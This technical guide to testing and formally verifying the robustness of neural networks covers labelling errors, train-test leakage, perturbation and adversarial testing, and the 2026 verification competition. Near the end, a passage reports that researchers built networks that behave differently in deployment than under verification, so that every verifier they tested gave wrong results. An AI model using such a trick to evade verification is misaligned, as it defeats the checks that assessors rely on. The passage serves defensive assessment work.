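Labelling errors that make the network look better are more dangerous than those that make it look worse, and fog makes them likely because it hides people from labellers too. Suppose 1,000 foggy images each show a person on a crossing, and the network misses 50 of them. If the labellers overlook 20 of those same people and mark the images "clear", the measured miss rate is 30 in 980, or 3.1%, instead of the true 5%. Teams often recheck only the images that the network seems to have got wrong. This corrects the labels that count against the network but leaves errors like these 20, where the network's wrong answer matches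 the wrong label.

Rechecking a random sample of all the images avoids that bias, but a second labeller may overlook the same people as the first. It is better to take the label from a source that fog does not affect, such as a record of where staff stood during a staged test, or the clear image that software used to make the foggy one.

Counting labels will not reveal these errors. Jung and colleagues deliberately damaged a table of hospital data. When they replaced half the entries in the affected columns with other entries from the same column, label completeness did not change. A supplier could therefore truthfully report 100% label completeness for a set with many wrong labels. Another measure, which used a language model to judge each entry against the rest of its row, fell by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that experiment used text and numbers rather than images.

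### Independence from the training data

A network can memorise its training images, so testing it on nearly identical images partly measures memorisation. The draft recommends that test data be "semantically independent" of the training data as far as practical. Two photographs of the same pedestrian taken a second apart are not independent in this sense, even though they are separate files, because their content is almost the same.

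*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measures how near-duplicates across training and test sets affect the accuracy of networks that classify malicious programs from pictures of their code. On the published training and test sets of three collections, accuracy differed by 15.8, 22.0 and 1.8 percentage points between test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and those without. Some of the gap may arise because programs that exist in many similar copies are easier to recognise even without a near-duplicate in the training set.

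Teams can search for near-duplicates with perceptual hashes, short codes that barely change when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. The search should include the data used to train any pretrained network they start from. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects developers' own estimates of how much large training sets gathered from the internet overlap with standard test sets. The estimates range from under 1% to 21.5%.

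Hashes can miss two frames from one drive if the view has changed between them, so it is safer to assign whole drives to either training or testing. *FLINT* (2026) takes this approach with 104,083 frames of off-road driving, which come from only 49 drives. For drives of equal length, the number of independent frames that would give the same amount of evidence is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between results within a drive. With 49 drives and a correlation of 0.1, the 104,083 frames are worth about 490 independent ones.

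Splitting data at random can hide a network's serious failure on later data. *TEMPEST* (2026) covers networks that identify drivers from recorded driving data. One earlier network scored 99.89% on a random split, but 33.35% when trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The paper's own network still scored 91.21% on the later data, so the random split had hidden a gap of almost 58 points between the two networks. An assessor can often suspect this fault from the written method alone. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) discusses a study of hand signals to rescue drones that reported a random 90/10 split and did not mention keeping each video's frames on the same side of the split.

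Separating data by time may not be enough either. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tests networks that separate the colours of surfaces from the lighting. Image quality was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time and 16.16 with new scenes. Squared error was therefore about 29% higher with new scenes than with the split by time. In driving, *StreamMapNet* (2023) found that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, also appeared in the training data. The effect depends on the task. For networks that draw road maps, *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports a modest performance gap between familiar and new places on maps of 60 by 30 metres, and a much larger one on maps of 100 by 50 metres.

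How to split the data into training and test sets therefore depends on where the network will be used. A network for a single crossing can be trained and tested on images from that crossing, provided the test images were taken on different days and show different people from the training images. A network that will be sold to new sites needs test images from crossings that were not used in training.

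### Cross-validation and bootstrap retraining

The draft also presents two methods that retrain the network on different parts of the data. In five-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into five parts, trains a network on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. In the draft's version of bootstrapping, the developer creates new training sets, each as large as the original, by drawing images at random and putting each one back after drawing it, then trains a network on each set. Each set leaves out about 37% of the original images and includes some of the others several times. According to the draft, similar scores across the networks suggest robustness.

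None of the networks trained during cross-validation is the one in the product. The spread of their scores shows how strongly the training procedure depends on the particular images, which helps a developer choose between procedures but gives little information about the finished network. Five networks that each miss 40% of people in fog would have similar scores, and if the data contain no snow, none of the five parts can test how a network performs in it. In the driver-identification tests, random ten-fold cross-validation gave about 99% for every network, including the one that fell to 33%. ISO/IEC describe cross-validation as only a rough estimate of how well performance holds up, useful for comparing algorithms on average.

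The draft also criticises the simplest method, a single split into training and test data, because the test set can contain features that are absent from the training data. This can be an advantage in a robustness test, since such features will also occur in service.

Cross-validation is more useful when the developer leaves out a whole site at a time. With images from 12 crossings, the developer trains 12 networks and tests each on the crossing left out of its training data. The scores estimate how well the training procedure works at a new site. They are relevant evidence if the supplier retrains the network for every customer, because the customer then relies on the procedure too. Each retrained network still needs its own test.

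Testers can also apply bootstrapping to the finished network without retraining it. They repeatedly draw random samples from its recorded test results and recalculate the miss rate each time. The spread of these rates gives a confidence interval. If the images come from video, testers should draw whole drives, because drawing single frames would make the interval far too narrow.

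## Running tests on data

Once the properties, thresholds and data are ready, testers can run the network. They either measure how much performance drops between two datasets or perturb each input and count the failures.

### Measuring a performance drop

1. Freeze the network, its settings and the cut-off for each label.
2. Run the network on the normal dataset and calculate the metric.
3. Run it on the perturbed dataset and calculate the same metric in the same way.
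4. Subtract the second score from the first.
5. Compare the upper confidence bound on the drop with the threshold.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how bad weather and darkness affect five networks that detect vehicles and people in street scenes. They trained the networks on 12,424 images from clear days, then tested them on 3,563 other clear-day images and 3,134 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses objects or reports false ones. Scores hardly changed in fog, but fell by 16% to 35% in rain and snow and by 50% to 63% at night.

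These figures are percentages of the clear-weather score, whereas the draft of Part 3 uses the difference between the two scores. The choice can change which network looks more robust. At night, the detector DETR's score fell from 0.28 to 0.10, the largest relative drop of the five (63%) but the smallest in points (18). YOLO11m's score fell from 0.68 to 0.32, a drop of 54% or 37 points. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore specify whether it limits the relative drop or the drop in points.

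The clear images came from one dataset and the others from a second, so the drops also include any differences in cameras, streets and labelling. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather. Fog is unlikely to explain this, although the foggy images contained only 23 buses. The formula Mahin and colleagues used counts every improvement as a drop of zero, which hides this warning sign. Comparing day and night images from the first dataset, which has both, would better isolate the effect of darkness.

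Averages can also hide large differences between types of object. At night, YOLO11m's score fell by 22% for cars and 91% for trucks, though the night images showed only 22 trucks. ISO/IEC allow testers to divide the data into regions and assess each one, but require them to justify the division so that it does not skew the result.

### Perturbing each input

1. Run the frozen network on a set of ordinary inputs and record its outputs.
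2. Apply the perturbation to each input, at one or more strengths.
3. Run the network on the altered inputs.
4. Check each new output against the property.
5. Count the failures and compare the upper bound on the failure rate with the threshold.

The measured failure rate depends on what counts as one test. Suppose testers darken each of 1,000 images to ten different levels, and the network fails on 100 of the images, at one level each. The failure rate is 1% if each altered image counts as a test and 10% if each original image does. The 10% figure suits a property that must hold at every level. It is also the safer basis for a confidence bound, because ten versions of one image are not independent samples.

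### Tests that need no labels

In software engineering, metamorphic testing means comparing a program's outputs with each other instead of with labels. A metamorphic relation is the rule that connects the outputs. One such relation is that darkening an image by 20% leaves its label unchanged.

The technique helps where the correct output is hard to define. For example, no single steering angle is correct for a photograph of a bend, but the angle should hardly change when the lighting changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DeepTest, an earlier method that uses relations about lighting and weather to test driving networks.

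For language, ISO/IEC give the example of CheckList, a method that automatically edits a large set of sentences. Testers can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add random web addresses to the end of social-media posts, and count how often the network's output changes.

A relation can also require the output to change. For example, it could require the car to slow down when testers add a pedestrian to the crossing ahead. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, then measures how often driving networks break them. The results depend on the quality of the relations, so three experts rated how well each one matched its traffic rule. The hardest part of the method is writing relations that cover the dangerous situations.

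Without labels, testers also cannot distinguish a new error from a correction. Suppose the crossing network misses 20 people in 1,000 images but finds 5 of them after testers brighten the images. A test that requires the network's output to stay the same counts those five corrections as failures. Testers can tell errors from corrections by labelling only the images whose output changed, but they will not find the 15 people whom the network missed both times.

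### The traffic-sign study

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) applied the per-input procedure to networks that recognise German traffic signs. The work grew out of a 2020 case study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

The test set contained 12,630 images of traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers adapted one network from an existing image classifier, and it labelled 99.0% of the images correctly. The other network was smaller, was trained only on traffic signs, and labelled 97.4% correctly.

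The properties fell into four groups:

- image noise
- changes to individual pixels, within an L0 or L∞ budget
- geometric changes, such as rotating, shifting, rescaling or blurring the image
- colour changes, such as brightness, contrast and hue

An image counted as robust to a property if the network gave the correct label under every change the property allowed. The robustness score was the share of robust images among those the network labelled correctly before any change. In practice, "robust" meant that the tests had found no allowed change that led to a wrong label. A score of 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees, for example, would mean that the tests had found a rotation within that range that led to a wrong label for 13.5% of the images scored.

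Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Under the L0 budget, the smaller network failed on more than a third of its images. Under the L∞ budget, it was robust on about half of its images, while the more accurate network was robust on almost none. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing the network that was far more fragile under the L∞ budget.

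Image size may explain part of the gap. The more accurate network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values, while the smaller one takes 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Tiny changes to many values can add up to a large change in the output. Berghoff and colleagues attribute some differences in robustness to image size and network structure, although they accounted for image size in the tests.

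Both networks scored highly for rotation and colour, but the researchers had trained them on images randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and recoloured. The networks did much worse on less familiar changes. They were much less robust when some parts of a sign became brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections, than when the brightness changed uniformly. Their robustness to stickers was very low. An assessor should therefore ask which perturbations the developers used in training, and check that the tests include others.

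### Combined perturbations

Berghoff and colleagues then applied two kinds of change at once. In one case, the robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it, and 85.5% for both together. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combined score would be 0.947 × 0.930, or 88.1%.

The combination also caused failures that neither change caused alone. Shifting made 5.3% of the images fail and rescaling 7.0%, so at most 12.3% failed at least one of the separate tests. But 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% of the images, or roughly 270, passed both separate tests and failed the combined one. Testing one change at a time could not have found these failures, even with more images.

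Separate tests are still useful, because they show which perturbation causes a failure, and ISO/IEC require them where possible.

Newer studies try to avoid running every combination of perturbations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examines five image and text tasks, including the same 12,630 traffic-sign images. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, make 216 combinations. The researchers ran the 91 combinations that involve at most two perturbations and used the results to predict the 125 that involve all three.

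They propose checking first whether the perturbations act independently. If a network labels 90% of images correctly with blur and 80% with low contrast, its expected score with both is 72% if the two act independently. A chi-squared test can show whether the measured scores differ from such predictions by more than chance would explain. But this calculation counts the network's ordinary errors twice. One of their networks scored 82.2% on unaltered images. Two harmless perturbations would each leave that score unchanged, but multiplying the two scores gives a prediction of 67.6% for the pair. Testers can avoid this by dividing each score by the score on unaltered images before multiplying.

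Where perturbations interact, TestifAI uses a statistical model trained on the 91 results. More than 90% of its estimates across all 216 combinations were within 10 percentage points of the measured score, although this includes the 91 used for training. For the 27 combinations with the strongest perturbations, the predicted average was off by up to 10.9 points. Such errors are too large for a decision about a 2-point threshold, but the estimates can help testers choose which combinations to run.

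Strong combinations can also produce images that nobody could recognise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,296 combinations of four perturbations for those that do the most damage at each level of resemblance to the original. These combinations used one to four perturbations. Finding them all required running between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, so the search sometimes saved little work. Because the search targets failures, the share of failures among its tests cannot serve as a failure rate.

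A person still has to check that the images are recognisable. In the TestifAI study, some images were recognisable while others with the same automatic realism score were not.

### Time series

For sensor readings over time, the order of the data matters as well as the perturbations. The Industrial AI Robustness Card from Windmann and colleagues is a standard form for recording such tests, with instructions for producing the results:

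1. Split the data chronologically, leaving a gap between the training and test periods.
2. List the stress scenarios. Use real episodes, such as a particular batch or machine, where they exist, and simulate faults where they do not.
3. Measure how far the data in each scenario differ from the training data.
4. Calculate every performance metric for each scenario, along with the network's uncertainty, and compare them with the normal test data.

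In the penicillin example, the network reads 90 successive measurements and forecasts the next 30 values of the concentration. The stress scenarios include noisy sensors, missing channels and other simulated faults. The researchers report no robustness scores in the text. They found that structuring the data and scenarios took most of the work. The completed card also lists what the scenarios omit, such as rare mechanical faults.

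In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven forecasting methods on air quality in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer and traffic on Californian freeways. Each method received 96 hours of readings and forecast the next 6 or 96 hours. The researchers simulated sensor faults by altering only the input readings, not the true future values, so any increase in error came from the fault.

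| Type of fault | Scenarios | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Drift, weakened signal, noise, a single spike | For noise, a standard deviation equal to the sensor's normal one |
| Wrong timing | Stretched or compressed readings | Part of the record stretched fivefold |
| Lost information | Stuck sensor, missing data | All sensors missing for half the period |

For each fault, the researchers drew the severity at random between zero and the strongest setting. They then divided the average squared error under that fault by the error without faults, so a ratio of 2 means that the fault doubles the error. They report the largest of the eight ratios, the error without faults and the error under the worst fault.

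All three figures are necessary. On the traffic data, a network called PatchTST had the lowest error without faults but the second-highest ratio. Another network, ModernTCN, had a lower error than PatchTST when each was under its worst fault. A simple method that repeats the previous day's traffic had a worst ratio of only 1.21, but its error without faults was 2.8 times PatchTST's, so its low ratio does not make it a good forecaster.

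The most damaging faults also differed between tasks. Wrong values, especially noise, did the most harm to forecasts of air quality and turbine power, while lost information most harmed transformer and traffic forecasts. When the researchers forecast only the transformer's oil temperature over 96 hours, instead of all seven readings, wrong values became the worst type of fault for all seven methods. A list of important faults for one product may therefore not suit another that uses the same sensors.

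Averaging over severity can hide a large rise in error confined to part of the range. If a forecaster's error stays normal in nine-tenths of the severity range and rises tenfold in the last tenth, its ratio is 1.9, the same as if the error had nearly doubled throughout. A curve of error against severity, which the robustness card recommends, would show the difference. The benchmark also tests only one fault at a time, and its severity scale does not reflect how often faults occur in service. The researchers recommend it for screening forecasters and state that its scores cannot certify safety.

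### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, software searches within the permitted bounds for a change to each input that makes the network fail. The result is the share of inputs for which it finds such a change.

Most searches use the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes as each input value changes. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of two such searches that ISO/IEC name, takes a single step:

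x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error).

The Fast Gradient Sign Method moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the limit.

A search can miss a harmful change. For the two-input neuron, slight changes to inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. With a budget of 0.6, it would stay at its starting point and report the label "clear" as robust. But inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 are within the budget and give an output of 0.59, above the 0.5 cut-off for "occupied".

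Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that developers can cause it by accident, for instance by adding noise inside a network or making its gradients very small. The network then looks robust because the search is weak. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 networks designed to resist adversarial changes. Their scores were lower than the original ones in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points, as Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*.

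An assessor can spot many weak searches by asking for results from several searches of different strength.

| Comparison | Sign of a weak search |
|---|---|
| One large step and many small ones | The single step finds more failures |
| A search with gradients and one without | The search without gradients finds more failures |
| Fewer steps and more steps | The number of failures is still rising at the highest number of steps |
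| A small budget and a very large one | Many images still pass with the very large budget |

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies versions of the first, second and fourth checks. For the third, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) states the general principle that a truly robust network should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack.

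The fourth check works because a large enough budget can remove all the information from an image. If every pixel value may change by 128 levels out of 255, any photograph can become the same plain grey image. The network gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for half of a test set with equal numbers of occupied and clear crossings. At least half the images must therefore fail, and a search that finds fewer failures has missed some.

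Passing these checks does not prove that the search was strong enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the items on its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Only a proof can rule out failures that the search missed.

The share of images that fail also does not measure the failure rate in service, because the search picks the most harmful change it can find. The more accurate traffic-sign network failed on almost every image under the L∞ budget but scored at least 93.9% with Gaussian noise, probably because random noise rarely forms a harmful pattern. Which result deserves more weight depends on whether anyone could tamper with the images.

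### Finding the causes of failures

After the tests, engineers look for conditions that the failures share. Berghoff and colleagues compared robust and non-robust images and found that a network failed more often in conditions such as direct sunlight and very low brightness.

Failures should be compared with successes because a common condition will appear in many failures even if it causes none. Suppose the crossing network misses 60 of 3,000 people, and 40 of those misses occur in low sun. If 300 of the people appear in low sun, the miss rate is 13.3% in low sun and 0.7% otherwise. If 2,000 of them do, the miss rate is 2% in both conditions, so low sun does not explain the misses.

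Even a large difference may have another cause, such as long shadows from low sun. Engineers can check this with minimal pairs, by adding glare to some images and shadows to others and seeing which change makes the network miss people. They then use the cause to decide where to resume work.

| Cause | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Return to the data and recheck a random sample, including images that passed |
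| Altered images that people cannot recognise either | Return to the property and justify a narrower bound |
| A condition that nobody had listed, such as reflections from wet rails | Return to the goals and add a perturbation, a property and a threshold |
| Poor performance in a condition that was already listed | Return the network to its developers, then test the new version on new data |

For the last of these, Berghoff and colleagues suggest adding selected, altered or synthetic images of the difficult condition to the training data. Under the robustness card, an organisation may also monitor the condition in service or accept the risk, though accepting it at a level crossing would need a strong justification.

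Testers should repeat the tests for every property after retraining a network, since retraining can invalidate earlier results. In the sensor-fault benchmark, training on adversarial examples made forecasts of air quality and turbine power less sensitive to their worst faults, but it made traffic forecasts more sensitive.

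## Proving properties with formal methods

Formal methods can rule out the failures that an adversarial search might miss, because they reason about a whole region of inputs at once.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC divide the work into three steps. First, engineers build a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system. For a trained network, this mostly means copying its weights and formulas, along with any scaling or cropping that other software applies to the input. They then write the requirement as a mathematical statement. Finally, they run a formal method, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

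### A small example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is y ≥ 0.7.

The quickest method is to track the range of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. That range includes values below 0.7, so the result is inconclusive.

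The lower bound of 0.6 is too pessimistic because it assumes that x₁ is 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other. Exact reasoning uses the same value of x₁ in both. Since both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. This lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which proves the requirement. If the requirement had been that y is at least 0.9, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4 would be a counterexample, because they give 0.8.

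Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, because the range it computes contains every value the output can take. It is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true property. A complete method can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time and memory.

### Solvers

A solver searches for a violation of the property. For the small network, it would look for permitted inputs that make y less than 0.7. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds.

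Apart from the ReLUs, every formula in such a network is linear, and standard software solves linear constraints quickly. But each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search these combinations by logic and use arithmetic to discard impossible ones.

Mixed-integer programming instead represents each choice by a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

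h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h to be zero. Neither neuron in the example needs such a variable, because the input to each is always positive. Good bounds on the neurons therefore greatly reduce the computation a solver needs.

Both kinds of solver are complete in exact arithmetic, but in the worst case each undecided neuron doubles the running time.

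### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. Intervals are the simplest. Other shapes, such as zonotopes and linear bounds, also record how different neurons depend on the same inputs, so using them would give y = 2x₂.

These shapes lose precision at neurons whose input could be either negative or positive. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above ReLU(z) is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. This overestimate can grow from layer to layer.

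Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network a few times, and tighter shapes take more. Tools can regain precision by splitting the problem and bounding each part, a technique called branch and bound. In the example, splitting the range of x₁ at 1.0 raises the lower bound to 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 in one half and 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 in the other, which proves the requirement. Halving the range of every input produces 32 parts for a network with five inputs but 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, so tools for images usually split on undecided neurons instead. Branch and bound can be complete, but then it can take as long as a solver in the worst case.

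### Reachability analysis and model checking

Reachability analysis computes the set of states that a system steered by a neural network could be in after each step. If the hospital robot's heading can be off by up to 1 degree either way, this set extends about 79 centimetres to each side after 30 seconds. With a metre of clearance on both sides, this proves that the robot won't touch a wall in that time. After 39 seconds the set reaches the walls and the analysis becomes inconclusive, although the robot might never touch them if its network corrects its course.

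The amount of computation depends on the number of steps as well as the size of the network. Each step usually adds some states the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If each step makes the set 10% too wide, the set is about 17 times its true width after 30 steps.

Model checking explores a system with a finite number of states. (Part 2 defines "model checking" as "formal expression of a theory", which was the 2022 draft's definition of "model".) If engineers divide the hospital floor into 10,000 squares and allow the robot five headings, there are 50,000 states. A model checker needs to visit each state only once, whereas there are about 10²¹ sequences of 30 headings. But adding one person who can stand on any square raises the number of states to 500 million. Engineers also need another method, such as abstract interpretation, to find out which headings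 the network can choose within each square.

### Aircraft collision avoidance and Reluplex

The best-known test case for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the best advice for each situation, and they explored replacing it with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

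*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that postpones the choice between a ReLU's two cases. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, adjusts their values to fix this, and splits into cases only if repeated fixes fail. After the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others. With a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three.

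Katz and colleagues then checked ten safety properties, which are still a standard benchmark. All 186 combinations of network and property had an answer in 2026. The order of the combinations shows which property each one tests.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Best tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45 |
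| 2: in similar situations, "clear" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1, false for 35 | Proved for 6, false for 39 |
| 3 and 4: never "clear" when the other aircraft is directly ahead | Each proved for all 42 networks tested | Each proved for 42, false for 3 |
| 7: no strong turn when the vertical separation is large | No answer | False |
| 8: "clear" or "weak left" when the separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | False | False |
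| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | Proved | Proved |

A counterexample can mean that the property is wrong rather than the network. Katz and colleagues reported that the failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour the advice they gave last. The counterexample to property 8, however, showed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

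Property 7 shows that a property can be false even when a long search is inconclusive. In 2026 the fastest tools found a counterexample in under two seconds, but an assessor in 2017 might have thought the property was probably true because a long search had not found one.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its main track grew from 16 sets of cases in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for which the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost.

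The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the cases come from one set of very small text classifiers, and without those cases the share settled is 91%.

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per case | Settled by the winner | Of which proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
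| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | About 3.5 minutes on average | 99 of 100 | 93 |
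| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 | 139 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 | 0 |

A supplier cannot use these shares to predict how many of its own properties a tool could prove. The proposers made several sets harder by removing cases that a simple method could already prove. They also shrank some networks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the winner proved 66 of 72 properties on an object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

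A team without specialists can still get useful results. The organisers' reference tool, which runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds, settled 46% of the cases.

### Scale

ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can have problems with scale but consider them applicable to all types of neural network. The results support this only in part. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner settled every case for a network with 138 million weights but only 62% of cases for transformers with about 70,000. Difficulty depends on the kinds of arithmetic in the network and the width of the region. Around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01, but it needed four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

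Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The proposer of one benchmark trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Only 5% timed out. But one network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in pixel values, labelled 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stayed correct under those changes for only 35%. Networks trained in the ordinary way can exceed 95% accuracy on the same ten classes. If a pedestrian detector missed far more pedestrians after such training, proofs about its remaining answers would not make it safer.

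### Local guarantees

Most proofs about images are local, so they guarantee nothing about the next person who walks onto the track.

This limit matters less for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, and tools can divide such a domain into parts and prove a property for each part. In one set of competition problems, tools had to determine whether safety conditions for simple controllers hold over the entire range of states, and the winner settled all 12 cases.

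For networks that process camera images, researchers have tried to reduce the number of inputs. One set of 60 properties concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers had earlier placed an image generator in front of this network, so that the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The winner proved 59 of the properties and refuted the other. Each proof covers a whole range of positions instead of one photograph, but only for images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a wet taxiway if the generator never draws one.

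### Proofs about idealised arithmetic

Most verification theory treats numbers as exact, while computers round them. In the small example, splitting the range of x₁ gave a lower bound of exactly 0.7 in both halves, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.7000000000000001 for one and 0.6999999999999998 for the other. A lower bound that is too high could in principle lead a tool to "prove" a false property. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

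Careful tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is still not enough, because it bounds the network's exact output rather than the output that the deployed computer calculates. The two can differ because the order of operations can change a result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

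Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the attack matters most when the assessor cannot trust the supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding is dangerous mainly when the output comes very close to the limit. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property, such as y ≥ 0.701, if they can justify a bound on the rounding error. They should also run every counterexample on the real software and test the arithmetic of the final hardware separately.

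### Specifications that miss real conditions

A proof can be correct but cover changes unlike those the system will meet in use. The traffic-sign cases allow each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 levels, which does not describe dirt, snow or a sticker. The moving-camera cases cover movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, but a camera on a mast beside a railway could move a hundred times as far in a light wind.

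The requirement on the output can also be weak. For the object detector, a property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, even if the detector reports ten other objects that are not there.

Bounds on the physical cause, such as visibility in the fog model, represent real conditions more closely. In another competition set, a generator learned to slant handwritten digits, and the winner proved 64 of 72 properties about the slanted images and refuted the other eight. But no verifier can show that a fog formula or an image generator is realistic.

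### Checking the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, in a set of cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases and was never wrong, although an AI system, Claude Code, wrote it in two months.

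Wrong proofs are hard to notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, and no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers gave ACT full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the proposers had already removed cases where a search could find one. On the set of slanted digits, ACT failed on seven of the eight false properties. An assessor should not rely on its 77 extra proofs without further evidence.

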